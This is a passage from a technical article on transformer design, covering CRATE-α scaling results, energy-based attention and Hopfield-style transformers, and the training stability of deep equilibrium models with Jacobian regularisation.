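The second step still distinguishes this block from an ordinary MLP. It subtracts ηDᵀDA₁ from the code, so when one column of the dictionary already accounts for part of a token, columns pointing in similar directions receive smaller entries. The hidden units of an ordinary MLP do not interact this way.

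This competition adds no weights because it reuses D, but it requires two more multiplications by a large matrix, so the block does about twice the arithmetic of an MLP. For a Base model with 16-pixel patches, Yang and colleagues report 25.8 billion operations per image, 47% more than the 17.6 billion for the corresponding ViT. The model also processed 38% fewer images per second (233 against 375). They call the extra computation slight, which understates these differences.

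CRATE-α-Base has 72.3 million parameters and ViT-Base has 86.5 million. Almost all of the difference comes from attention, where CRATE-α uses one matrix for queries, keys and values and the ViT uses three. The success of CRATE-α is therefore evidence about a network that keeps CRATE's attention block but whose other block is close to a standard MLP. The same group's later model, ToST, uses a conventional MLP.

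### What happened at larger sizes?

Yang and colleagues trained Base and Large versions of CRATE-α on ImageNet-21K, then fine-tuned them (continued training at a lower learning rate) on ImageNet-1K. They also varied the patch size. A 224×224-pixel image yields 49 patches when each patch is 32 pixels wide and 784 when each is 8 pixels wide, so smaller patches give the network finer detail but require much more computation.

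| Patch size in pixels | CRATE-α-Base | CRATE-α-Large | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.5% | 80.2% | 3.7 |
| 16 for Base, 14 for Large | 81.2% | 83.9% | 2.7 |
| 8 | 83.2% | 85.1% | 1.9 |

The Large model has about 3.5 times as many parameters as the Base model, close to the ratio in the original CRATE. Even the smallest gain in the table is nearly four times CRATE's half-point gain. This is good evidence that CRATE-α benefits from size, but determining how much of the improvement over CRATE comes from the new block would require a CRATE-Large trained on the same data.

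Yang and colleagues used a fairly conventional training recipe, with the AdamW optimiser, batches of 4,096 images and 91 epochs (passes through the data) in each stage. The learning rate rose gradually over 10 epochs and then declined. They give one peak learning rate for pre-training, 8 × 10⁻⁴, and mention no separate value for the Large model. The training loss improved steadily with model size, and they describe no divergence. These runs give no sign that CRATE-α is unusually sensitive or unstable, although a setting that works at two sizes may not be the best one for either.

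The main practical obstacle was the amount of compute required. The 85.1% model took about 39,000 core-hours on Google's TPU v3 chips. Pre-training with 32-pixel patches and switching to 8-pixel patches only for fine-tuning cut this to about 6,100 core-hours, and accuracy fell only to 84.2%.

To compare CRATE-α more closely with an ordinary transformer, Yang and colleagues trained a Large model with 16-pixel patches on 336-pixel images. It reached 84.6%, against 85.2% for a ViT-Large that ran at the same speed and used slightly less computation. At Base size the gap had been 2.8 points (81.2% against 84.0%), and they suggest that it closes as the models grow. Some of the narrowing is probably due to the higher resolution, though, because the Base version of CRATE-α used 224-pixel images.

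To test a Huge model with 527 million parameters, the researchers moved to DataComp1B, a dataset of more than a billion images with captions. They trained the image half of the network to match images with their captions, while the text half, taken from an earlier project, stayed fixed. The resulting model can classify ImageNet photographs "zero-shot", meaning without training on ImageNet's labels, by finding the category name that best matches each image. Huge reached 72.3% accuracy, 2.5 points above Large, which was 9.0 points above Base.

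An ordinary ViT of the Huge size did better still. Yang and colleagues trained it to see how high performance could go, and changed the recipe to use larger batches, shorter captions, a longer warm-up and extra image distortions. They write that these modifications "help stabilize training". This is their paper's only mention of stabilising a training run, and it concerns the ViT. They do not report training both networks with the same recipe, so the remark does not show that the ViT was less stable, and the ViT's lead does not cleanly measure the difference between the two designs.

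The language modelling results are less favourable. The next table shows the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The figure for the smaller GPT-2 comes from the textbook by Buchanan and colleagues, and the rest appear in both the textbook and the 2024 paper.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Share of planned training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Base | 60 million | 3.37 | 100% |
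| CRATE-α-Small | 57 million | 3.28 | 80% |
| CRATE-α-Base | 120 million | 3.14 | 55% |
| GPT-2, smaller version | 64 million | 3.04 | not stated |
| GPT-2-Base | 124 million | 2.85 | 100% |

The first two rows compare CRATE and CRATE-α at nearly the same number of parameters, unlike any of the image comparisons on matched data. CRATE-α reached a loss 0.09 lower with a fifth less training. This suggests that the wider block uses parameters better, and that the gains on images do not come only from the added parameters.

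Yang and colleagues stopped both CRATE-α runs early because of limited time and computing resources, so the Base model's loss would probably have fallen below 3.14 with full training. It might still not have caught up with GPT-2, since even the GPT-2 with 64 million parameters has a lower loss than CRATE-α with 120 million. Doubling the size lowered the loss by 0.14 for CRATE-α and 0.19 for GPT-2, though the larger CRATE-α had completed less of its training than the smaller one. In these few runs, CRATE-α's gain from size was not far from GPT-2's, but it started from a higher loss. In their 2026 textbook, Buchanan and colleagues repeat the 2024 losses without adding completed runs and acknowledge that a gap with GPT-2 remains.

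## What does it take for attention to lower an energy?

CRATE's attention step was derived from the gradient of a coding rate, but simplifying the calculation made the step differ from that gradient. Energy-based transformers are instead designed around an energy whose exact gradient contains a softmax. Such an energy exists for a single token attending to fixed vectors. Extending it to a full transformer layer restricts what the layer's weights can learn, and several standard parts of a transformer make it hard to guarantee that the energy falls.

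### Attention as a memory search

In the Hopfield network of Ramsauer and colleagues, a state x moves towards whichever of the stored patterns ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on it resembles. Up to a constant, the network's energy is

E(x) = ½‖x‖² − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β ξᵢ·x).

The first term keeps the state from growing without limit. The second gets lower as x comes to resemble one of the patterns, and β sets how strongly the best match dominates. The update is

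x_new = Σᵢ pᵢ ξᵢ, where the weights pᵢ are the softmax of β ξᵢ·x.

This is attention with x as the query and the patterns as both keys and values.

The energy E cannot rise because its first term curves upwards and its second curves downwards. A function that curves downwards never rises above its tangents, so replacing the second term with its tangent at the current x gives an upper bound on E that touches E at x. The update moves to the lowest point of this bound. E at the new point is no higher than the bound there, which is no higher than E at x.

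Suppose the stored patterns are the numbers +1 and −1, with β = 2 and a starting state of 0.5. Softmax gives the patterns weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the state moves to 0.76 and the energy falls from about −0.44 to −0.49. The next two updates move the state to 0.91 and 0.95, and it settles near 0.96 with an energy of −0.51. It doesn't reach +1 because the other pattern still has a little weight. With β at 1 or below, every starting state drifts to 0, the average of the two patterns, instead of settling near one of them.

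The same update is a gradient descent step of size 1, since the gradient of E is x − Σᵢ pᵢξᵢ. This full step never increases E, whereas gradient methods usually need a carefully chosen step size. The guarantee requires the patterns to stay fixed and each pattern to serve as its own value, and a transformer layer normally meets neither condition.

### Why a rotation cannot follow an energy

An update that follows the negative gradient of an energy must have a symmetric Jacobian, because the Jacobian's entries are, up to sign, second derivatives of the energy, which do not depend on the order of differentiation. A general equilibrium layer may not have a symmetric Jacobian.

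The rule that sends (x, y) to (−y, x), a 90-degree rotation about the origin, fails this test because the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are −1 and 1. Subtracting the old point to get the movement changes only the diagonal, so the movement fails too. Arrows pointing along (−y, x) circle the origin, and they can't all point downhill. If they did, a walk around the circle would descend the whole way and still end at its starting height.

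However, a layer can lower an energy without following its gradient exactly. For the energy ½(x² + y²), the movement (−x − y, x − y) adds a rotation to the gradient step. The movement's Jacobian is not symmetric, but the points still spiral inwards, and a step of one tenth of this movement multiplies the energy by 0.82. Checking the Jacobian for symmetry therefore tests whether a layer could be a plain gradient step, but a layer that fails this test may still lower some energy if its movement keeps a downhill component.

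### What an energy demands of the weights

Let a token z attend to fixed tokens hᵢ, and write the score between them as zᵀWhᵢ, where W = W_QᵀW_K combines the query and key weights. The corresponding energy is −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β zᵀWhᵢ), and its downhill direction is Σᵢ pᵢWhᵢ, where pᵢ are the softmax weights of the scores scaled by β. To move z in this direction, attention must use W to produce the values as well as the scores. Ordinary attention instead outputs Σᵢ pᵢVhᵢ, where V combines separately learned value and output weights.

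The Jacobian of ordinary attention with respect to z is βVCWᵀ, where C is the attention-weighted covariance of the tokens hᵢ. It is symmetric if V is a multiple of W, but generally not if V and W are unrelated. For example, suppose W is the identity, V rotates vectors by 90 degrees, and the tokens are spread equally in two dimensions. Then the Jacobian is a multiple of the rotation above.

Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, state this condition as a theorem. They give each pair of tokens a spring energy, ½‖z − Whᵢ‖², and combine these energies into a free energy. One gradient step on the free energy equals standard attention if V is a fixed multiple of W and if z and all the Whᵢ have the same length. The lengths must be equal because the spring energy contains ‖z‖² and ‖Whᵢ‖² as well as the product zᵀWhᵢ, and attention uses only the product. If the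 lengths vary but stay below a limit, attention descends on an upper bound of the free energy. Unlike the bound in the Hopfield proof, this one need not equal the energy at the current state, so lowering the bound does not guarantee that the energy falls.

An MLP is restricted in a similar way. The energy −½ Σₘ ReLU(wₘ·x)² has the downhill direction WᵀReLU(Wx), where the rows of W are the vectors wₘ, so the second layer has to be the transpose of the first. An ordinary MLP can detect one pattern in a token and add an unrelated one, but this tied version can only add more of the patterns it detects.

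### Moving tokens, alternating layers and normalisation

In self-attention, the stored patterns are themselves tokens, and they all move at once, so updates that would each lower the energy alone can fail to lower it together. For example, let the energy be ½(x + y)², and start at (1, 0). Setting x = 0 minimizes the energy when y = 0, and setting y = −1 minimizes it when x = 1. Either move alone brings the energy to zero, but making both at once gives (0, −1), where the energy is still ½. Repeating the procedure returns to (1, 0).

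One solution is to define a single energy for the whole sequence and take small steps down its exact gradient. Each token then appears in the energy both as a query and as a key for other tokens, so its gradient has two attention terms instead of the usual one. The extra term passes information to each token from the tokens that attend to it. A next-token language model cannot use this term, because later tokens would influence the representations used to predict them.

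A standard block also applies attention and the MLP one after the other. Even if each lowers its own energy, it may raise the other's. For instance, suppose the first layer moves a number z to the minimum of ½(z − 1)², and the second moves it to the minimum of ½(z + 1)². Starting from z = 0, where the sum of the two energies is at its minimum of 1, the layers move z to 1 and then to −1, and the sum is 2 at both points. Computing both updates from the same input and adding them avoids this problem, because the combined update is a gradient step on the sum.

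*Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yang, Huang and Wipf, 2022) covers the whole transformer block. According to *YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026), it constructs an energy whose descent steps closely match a transformer's forward pass. It uses majorisation-minimisation, which lowers a function by minimising an upper bound that touches it, as in the Hopfield proof. The match is not exact, so the energy's descent steps still differ from the steps of a transformer with freely learned weights.

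Normalisation causes a subtler problem, because most transformers compute attention from the normalised token g but add the result to the unnormalised token x. In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) multiply the downhill direction by a matrix η, which they call the inference rate, and work out which choices of η lower the energy. Without normalisation, the energy falls for small steps if the symmetric part of η has no negative eigenvalues, and η may also contain any amount of rotation. With normalisation, the only fixed η they found to guarantee descent is a positive number times the diagonal matrix of the normalisation layer's scale factors. Normalisation removes the part of a movement that only changes a token's length. This part points in a different direction for each token, so a general η cannot suit all of them.

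### Transformers built from an energy

Hoover and colleagues introduced the Energy Transformer in 2023. It has one energy for all the tokens together, made up of an attention term and a Hopfield term:

E = −(1/β) Σₕ Σ_A log Σ_B exp(β g_BᵀJₕg_A) − Σ_A Σₘ G(ξₘ·g_A).

The indices A and B run over tokens, h over heads, and m over stored patterns. Jₕ combines the key and query weights of head h, and G is a scalar function whose derivative acts as the activation function. The model repeats one block with the same weights, and each repetition is a gradient step of fixed size. The attention has no separate value or output matrix, and the Hopfield term uses the same matrix ξ to read and write patterns.

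The Energy Transformer fills in missing parts of images and graphs. According to Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, it suits this task because the masked tokens can move quickly towards the missing content while the visible ones stay almost still. Language modelling requires every token to turn into the next one. A simple causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, also breaks the Energy Transformer's guarantee that its updates lower the energy.

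Dehmamy and colleagues therefore built NRGPT, short for eNeRgy-GPT, which gives each token its own energy that depends only on that token and the ones before it. The first token's energy depends on no other token, so it falls until it settles. The second token's energy can rise or fall while the first token is changing, but must fall once the first has settled, and so on along the sequence. They call this asymptotic stability. Their argument treats each change in energy as a derivative, so it applies to small steps. The guarantee may also begin too late to matter in practice, since their models for web text used 1,024 tokens and, in the best configurations, 6 or 12 repetitions.

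To test the prediction, they trained a model on ListOps, a set of nested arithmetic problems, and ran it for 30 steps with η fixed at the identity. Every token's energy was lower at the end than at the start, although some energies rose along the way. In a separate 100-step model with an unconstrained η, the energies also settled, although the theory does not guarantee this. They acknowledge that the conditions that guarantee descent do not necessarily give the best-performing models.

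The main language-modelling comparison used OpenWebText. One baseline was a recurrent GPT, which also repeats a single layer, but that layer is not derived from an energy. This helps separate the effect of repeating a layer from the effect of requiring an energy. The table gives each model's best validation loss, first with all token vectors 768 numbers long and then with roughly equal parameter counts.

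| Comparison | Model | Parameters | Best validation loss | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | GPT | 124 million | 2.92 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Equal width | Recurrent GPT | 85 million | 3.41 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Equal width | NRGPT | 90 million | 3.40 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Equal size | GPT | 124 million | 2.93 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Equal size | Recurrent GPT | 126 million | 3.08 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Equal size | NRGPT | 128 million | 3.30 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

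At equal width, repeating one layer accounts for essentially all of the drop in quality, and the energy adds nothing measurable to it. At equal size, NRGPT is 0.22 worse than the recurrent GPT. Widening lowered the best loss by 0.33 for the recurrent model but by only 0.10 for NRGPT.

This looks like a capacity ceiling, but poor tuning could produce the same numbers. The best learning rate for NRGPT fell more than threefold as the model widened, while the recurrent GPT's peak rate stayed the same. NRGPT's training loss was also high, at 3.29, so the model fit its training text poorly. A restrictive layer could cause that, as could training for a limited number of steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵.

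Dehmamy and colleagues report that the energy constraint makes NRGPT more sensitive to hyperparameters than the GPT variants. At equal width, the standard deviation of validation loss was 0.073 over three NRGPT runs, 0.037 over five runs of the recurrent GPT, and 0.005 over five runs of the ordinary GPT. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate. On a smaller dataset of Shakespeare's works, they found that recurrent models in general were sensitive to the learning rate and its schedule, so the repeated layer probably causes part of this sensitivity. They mention no runs that diverged.

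The other results are closer. On ListOps, the recurrent GPT learned the task at about 23,000 parameters and the two NRGPT variants at about 24,000 and 30,000. On Shakespeare, NRGPT matched the recurrent GPT's validation loss and overfitted less. NRGPT scored 29.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against 28.0% for GPT, but random guessing gives 25%, and Dehmamy and colleagues advise caution. NRGPT needs up to twice as much arithmetic per step as a recurrent GPT with the same number of parameters.

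One advantage of an explicit energy is that researchers can measure it at every step. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) uses the energies from a six-step NRGPT as candidate predictors of how long people take to read a passage.

Other designers chose an energy that pushes tokens apart. Hu, Zou and Xu (2025) argue in *Hyperspherical Energy Transformer with Recurrent Depth* that if all tokens lower an ordinary Hopfield energy together, they will collapse into one cluster. In their model, Hyper-SET, the attention energy has the opposite sign, so lowering it spreads the tokens over a sphere within each head's subspace. A second energy, −½ Σ ReLU(dₘ·xᵢ)², pulls the tokens towards a set of learned directions dₘ in the full space. Because the attention energy covers all tokens at once, its gradient contains both attention terms, and the layer computes both.

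Hyper-SET alternates the two steps, and a small network sets their sizes from the input and the step number. The step sizes aren't constrained to be positive, so training could have made the layers raise the energy. Hu and colleagues, who had earlier shown CRATE's attention raising its objective, measured both energies in the trained model and found that they fell on Sudoku puzzles and CIFAR-10 images. On Sudoku, the energies kept falling when the model ran for more steps than it did in training.

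The next table compares Hyper-SET with a transformer and with CRATE on image classification. Each model applies a single layer 12 times.

| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.07 million | 84.6% | 54.4% | 57.8% |
| CRATE | 0.75 million | 80.7% | 49.3% | 53.2% |
| Hyper-SET | 1.24 million | 84.6% | 54.2% | 54.8% |
| Hyper-SET, widened | 1.98 million | 85.3% | 55.9% | 56.0% |

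Hyper-SET uses its parameters well on the two smaller datasets but, even when widened, trails the transformer by about two points on ImageNet-100. It solved 54.7% of the Sudoku boards, compared with 49.3% for the transformer. It needed 8.1 million parameters and twice as many steps to reconstruct partly hidden images about as well as an 8.9-million-parameter transformer.

Hu and colleagues report no failed training runs. They started the step-size network's weights at zero to help convergence over many steps, a common precaution in deep networks. All of these models are tiny, and the transformer baselines also repeat one layer, a restriction that large transformers normally avoid. When they let the small Hyper-SET learn several distinct layers, its advantage over the transformer did not extend beyond two layers, although a larger version kept its lead. The results show that a layer can follow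 its energy and perform respectably, but the models are too small to show whether training would stay stable at the scale of a language model.

### Reading ordinary transformers as optimisers

Some researchers apply the same mathematics to transformers that were not derived from an energy. This adds no restrictions on the weights, but the conclusions are weaker.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that practical attention layers rarely satisfy the condition in their theorem. They suggest that a free value matrix may give the model a better path to the minimum. That may be true, but a free value matrix also removes the guarantee that the model moves towards a minimum.

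Zimin and colleagues are more explicit about this. They interpret attention as a gradient step on an energy of interaction between tokens, and the MLP as a gradient step on a separate energy for each token. Learned matrices modify both gradients. The value matrix can make tokens attract or repel one another, and the effect may differ between layers, so they do not claim that a transformer consistently raises or lowers one fixed energy.

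If a learned matrix can modify the gradient in any way, a layer described as a "gradient step" need not lower the energy. Multiplying the gradient by −1 turns descent into ascent, and multiplying it by a rotation can make successive steps circle. The description still constrains the layer, because the same matrix has to apply to every token.

It can still be a useful source of designs. The YuriiFormer of Zimin and colleagues adds Nesterov acceleration, a classical method in which each step carries some momentum from earlier ones. The network keeps a set of velocities alongside the tokens. In each half of the block, it moves the tokens ahead along their velocities, computes attention or the MLP at that point, and uses the result to update the velocities and then the tokens. It leaves the attention and MLP unchanged.

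They trained 124-million-parameter models on short stories and web text, and 354-million-parameter models on web text. Every method received the same batches in the same order. YuriiFormer consistently reached a lower loss than the ordinary GPT baseline. This supports the optimisation analogy as a guide to design, but the velocities also give information a second route through the network, which might help even if the layers aren't minimising anything. Ren and colleagues likewise derive new forms of attention from momentum methods and Newton's method, and call their experimental evidence preliminary.

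### When a network computes the energy

A designer can satisfy the symmetry condition without restricting any layer by having the network output a single number, the energy, and differentiating the whole network to obtain the update. This works because the gradient of any smooth scalar function has a symmetric Jacobian, however complicated the function.

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. An Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) receives a context and a candidate prediction, such as a distribution over possible next words, and computes an energy that should be low when the prediction fits the context. The prediction starts as random noise, and a few steps of gradient descent on the energy improve it. Training backpropagates the prediction loss through those steps to update the network's weights.

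An EBT is white-box only in its outer procedure, where each step has the known purpose of lowering the energy. The network that computes the energy is a standard transformer with a modified attention pattern. Gladstone and colleagues found that easy words such as "the" reached low energies quickly, while harder ones such as "problem" did not. The energy is therefore a useful measure of confidence, but it does not explain why the network prefers one word to another.

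They avoid the weight restrictions but need more computation, because training has to differentiate a gradient and the network has to process both the observed and the predicted tokens. By their estimate, each optimisation step takes about 3.33 times as much computation as training an ordinary transformer, and their usual two steps take 6.66 times as much.

Poor choices of the step size or the number of steps often made training unstable, and Gladstone and colleagues could not train models successfully with more than two or three steps. They attribute this to the long chain of calculations that the training gradient has to pass through. The initial step size was 500 for the main text models and 30,000 for the video models, which also needed a learning rate a third of the ordinary transformer's.

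The model has two versions. The more stable one blocks the training gradient between steps, so that each step learns separately, and it learns its own step size. The other lets the gradient pass between steps and adds random noise, random step sizes and numbers of steps, and a replay buffer that restarts the search from earlier predictions, all meant to smooth the energy landscape. These techniques mattered most when the model took extra steps after training. On a bracket-matching test, taking extra steps and choosing among several candidates improved perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 18.7%. Without random step sizes, the improvement was only 0.2%.

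Gladstone and colleagues report that EBTs improve up to 35% faster than a strong standard transformer recipe as the amount of training text increases. The advantage was slight when they increased the number of parameters or the total computation. Their largest models had about 800 million parameters.

These percentages compare rates of improvement, not performance. In one matched comparison on text, the EBT had worse perplexity on its training distribution (33.4 against 31.4) but did better on three of four other tasks. On video, EBTs had a higher loss at the smaller sizes but improved more than 33% faster as they grew. The prediction that EBTs will overtake ordinary transformers at the scale of leading language models extrapolates these trends to about a thousand times more data.

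The instability of EBTs only weakly supports the idea that transparency makes networks hard to train, because the network inside an EBT is as opaque as any other transformer. The difficulty comes from training through a sequence of optimisation steps.

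## Why do equilibrium models grow unstable during training?

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) avoids the chain of steps that made Energy-Based Transformers hard to train, because its gradient depends only on the fixed point, not on the solver's route to it. However, finding that point and computing the gradient both depend on how strongly the layer responds to its own output, and this response tends to grow during training.

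### The forward pass and the gradient

A DEQ with layer f and input x has to find the state z* for which z* = f(z*, x). The simplest way is to start from zero and apply the layer until nothing changes. In their 2019 paper, Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which usually needs fewer steps. It looks for the state at which the gap g(z) = f(z, x) − z is zero, and each step is

z_new = z − αB g(z),

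where α is a step size and B approximates the inverse of the gap's Jacobian. B starts as −I, so the first step with α = 1 simply applies the layer once. Each later step corrects B according to how much the gap has just changed. The solver stops when the gap is small enough or when it reaches a limit on function evaluations, meaning applications of the layer.

To train the model, a program has to work out how z* moves when a weight θ changes. The change alters what the layer computes, and the altered state then feeds back into the layer. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

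dz*/dθ = J dz*/dθ + ∂f/∂θ, and therefore dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ,

where J is the layer's Jacobian with respect to its state, taken at z*. This is the implicit function theorem, and it requires I − J to have an inverse. The formula contains no intermediate states, so the program doesn't have to store them, and memory use stays well below that of a stack of layers.

For a language model, J is far too large to write out. The state for one passage in the experiments described below has about 110,000 numbers, so J would have about 12 billion entries. The program instead solves u = uJ + ∂ℓ/∂z* for the row vector u, where ℓ is the training loss, and multiplies u by ∂f/∂θ. Finding u is a second, linear fixed-point problem.

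Near z*, each application of the layer multiplies the remaining error by approximately J, and each repetition of the equation for u multiplies its error by exactly J. Convergence in both problems therefore depends on J's spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the radius is below 1, plain repetition converges when it starts close enough to z*, but it converges more slowly as the radius approaches 1.

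### A layer with one number

The scalar layer f(z) = az + x shows how these effects grow together. Its Jacobian is a, and its fixed point z* is x/(1 − a). Iterating from zero multiplies the error by a at each step, while the gradient of z* with respect to the input is 1/(1 − a). The last two columns of the table show what share of that gradient a program obtains if it stops early.

| a | Iterations to cut the error a thousandfold | Gradient factor 1/(1 − a) | Share of gradient after 30 iterations | Share after 12 iterations |
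|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 66 | 10 | 96% | 72% |
| 0.99 | 688 | 100 | 26% | 11% |

With a = 0.5, the output hardly changes after ten applications, so a ten-layer stack could do nearly everything the model does. A model that benefits from more rounds of processing needs a value of a closer to 1. This makes it act like a deeper network, but the solver needs more iterations and small changes in the weights have larger effects. The gradient of the output with respect to a is x/(1 − a)², which for x = 1 rises from 4 to 100 to 10,000 across the three rows.

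The shares in the table follow from a short sum. After m repetitions from zero, the backward calculation has added 1 + a + a² and so on to aᵐ⁻¹, which equals (1 − aᵐ)/(1 − a). Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models*, prove that the truncated gradient of a linear DEQ with a one-number state is exactly 1 − aᵐ times the true one. In this case, stopping early shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. But a layer with many numbers has many eigenvalues. Stopping after 30 iterations keeps nearly all of the gradient along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5 but only a quarter of it along one with eigenvalue 0.99, so the combined gradient points in a different direction from the true one. The forward solve adds another error because it only approximates the fixed point that the formula assumes.

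Taking a few more terms doesn't always help. With two terms, the factor is 1 − a², which is zero at a = −1. In an example from Dandapanthula and Ramdas, training with two terms stalls there, and the model multiplies its input by 1.12 when it should multiply by 1. Training with one term succeeds from the same starting point.

Slow convergence and large gradients can also occur separately. With a = −0.99, plain repetition again takes 688 iterations, but the gradient factor is only about 0.5. With a = 2, repetition moves away from the fixed point at −x, although a better solver can still find it. Broyden's method solves any of these one-number equations after two evaluations, because two points determine the slope of a straight line. It can't solve for a state with 110,000 numbers this quickly, because each step corrects B in only one direction.

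Drift towards a = 1 can stop before a reaches 1. Suppose the layer is f(z) = az + bx and has to learn to multiply its input by c. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that when gradient descent takes very small steps, b² + (1 − a)² stays constant. If a reached 1, b could not also be zero, so the output would grow without limit and the loss would rise, which cannot happen under gradient descent with such small steps. The model therefore moves towards instability only as far as the task requires. By their formula, a model that starts with a = 0 and b = 1 ends at a ≈ 0.86 for c = 10 and at a ≈ 0.99 for c = 100. Their theorems cover only linear models and single neurons, so experiments are needed to find out how far a transformer layer drifts.

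### What happens in larger models

Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) provide the main experimental evidence in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*. They write that a DEQ at the end of training can need more than three times as many function evaluations as at the start to reach the same precision. They attribute this to the model learning to act like a deeper network, an intuition they did not test separately. The increase also appears in models that are mathematically guaranteed to converge, because the guarantee doesn't determine how fast they converge.

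DEQ users usually cap the number of evaluations the solver can make. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues found that a capped solver stopped further and further from the fixed point as training went on. The backward solve also got less accurate, and the size of the Jacobian grew along with the errors. The model still reached good accuracy, so a DEQ can tolerate some error in its gradients.

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is less tolerant of changes to its layer than an ordinary transformer. Ordinary transformers commonly place normalisation either after each sublayer (Post-LN) or before it (Pre-LN). The original DEQ used Post-LN, which limits the size of the state before it re-enters the layer. When Bai and colleagues switched to Pre-LN in 2021, the solver diverged after about 25,000 training steps. Removing weight normalisation, which controls the length of each weight vector separately from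 its direction, made it collapse after about 18,000. *TorchDEQ* (2023), a retrospective released with a software library for these models, lists the skill that DEQs require as a possible obstacle to wider use.

Weight decay, the obvious remedy, shrinks all weights slightly at each step, but it did not help. In one language-modelling run, the model began to diverge after 50,000 steps, and its perplexity rose above 500. Bai and colleagues explain that small weights do not ensure a well-behaved Jacobian when the layer contains a component as non-linear as attention.

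The problems described so far concern a model of fixed size that becomes harder to solve as training continues. Showing that transparency causes trouble at scale would require evidence that larger models fare worse, and the 2021 results provide little. On ImageNet, an image DEQ with 18 million parameters used 27 evaluations, and one with 63 million used 30.

### Penalising the Jacobian

To limit the drift, Bai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalises large Jacobians. Ideally it would penalise the spectral radius, but calculating that at every training step takes too much compute. They penalised the Frobenius norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J and is never smaller than the spectral radius.

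The program can estimate this sum without writing J down. It draws a vector ε of random numbers from a standard bell curve and computes the product εᵀJ. The squared length of the result equals the sum of the squared entries on average. For instance, if J has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3), the product is (ε₁, 2ε₁ + 3ε₂), and its squared length averages 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Training then minimises

ℓ + γ‖εᵀJ‖²/d,

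where d is the number of entries in the state and γ sets the strength of the penalty. One random vector per example is enough, because averaging over a batch reduces the noise. The backward solve already computes products of this kind, so the estimate costs about as much as one extra backward step. Because the penalty can hurt accuracy, Bai and colleagues applied it in only a random 35% of training steps for language and 5% for CIFAR-10.

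They tested it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words. The ordinary transformer in the comparison, an 18-layer Transformer-XL, has 110 million parameters, and the DEQs have 98 million. The last column gives training time relative to the ordinary transformer.

| Model | Evaluations in training | Evaluations in testing | Perplexity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
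| Transformer-XL | | | 24.1 | 1 |
| DEQ, Post-LN | 30 | 30 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| The same DEQ, stopped early in testing | 30 | 12 | 29.2 | 3.1 |
| DEQ, Post-LN | 20 | 20 | 26.0 | 2.2 |
| DEQ, Post-LN | 15 | | diverged | |
| DEQ, Pre-LN | 30 | | diverged | |
| DEQ, Post-LN, with penalty | 13 | 12 | 24.9 | 1.4 |
| DEQ, Pre-LN, with penalty | 14 | 14 | 24.5 | 1.5 |

Without the penalty, the Post-LN model matches the ordinary transformer when allowed 30 evaluations. Stopping the trained model after 12 evaluations raises perplexity by more than five points, because the model is still far from its fixed point. Training with 20 evaluations from the start raises perplexity less, but with 15 the gradients become so noisy that the model diverges. In a run limited to 16, Bai and colleagues saw the spectral radius rise sharply early in training, and perplexity rose soon after. An unpenalised DEQ can therefore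 avoid divergence by using more computation, provided its layer has a suitable form.

The penalty halves the training time and stabilises the Pre-LN version, but perplexity is 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than the best unpenalised model's. Training memory rises from 3.9 to 4.8 gigabytes, still far below the ordinary transformer's 9.0. On ImageNet, the larger image model's accuracy falls from 77.5% to 76.8%, while its evaluations drop from 30 to 15.

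Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty "does not fundamentally solve the growing instability problem", because the Jacobian still grows, only more slowly. One likely reason is that dividing by d makes the penalty a kind of average. In a state with 100,000 numbers, one direction with eigenvalue 1.5 adds almost nothing to the average, yet it is enough to make plain repetition diverge. Raising γ helps only partly, because a strong penalty competes with the prediction loss. On CIFAR-10 with six evaluations, accuracy was 92.9% at γ = 0.1, 93.1% at 0.6 and 92.7% at 1.2.

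Some tasks also need many evaluations regardless of the penalty. A convolutional layer that looks at 5-by-5-pixel neighbourhoods cannot carry information across a 1,024-pixel image in six applications. Forcing it to settle that quickly would prevent distant parts of the image from influencing one another. Bai and colleagues suggest that attention suits DEQs better because it connects all positions in a single application.

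The regularisation penalty changes which weights training finds, but the output is still defined by z* = f(z*, x), so the calculation is as transparent as before. Kuang and colleagues argue that empirical regularisation weakens a model's white-box character, but that criticism therefore has little force here. *DEFlow*, an October 2026 DEQ for reinforcement learning, still relies on the same background theory and lists Jacobian regularisation as a way to improve the convergence of the gradient solve.

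### Building convergence into the weights

A stricter approach is to allow only weights for which a fixed point must exist. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, did this for layers of the form

f(z, x) = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

where W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU that acts on each number separately.

An equilibrium layer can fail with ordinary weights even when its state is a single number. For example, f(z) = ReLU(2z + c) has no fixed point if c = 1. If c = −1, it has two, at 0 and 1, so the equation alone does not determine the model's output.

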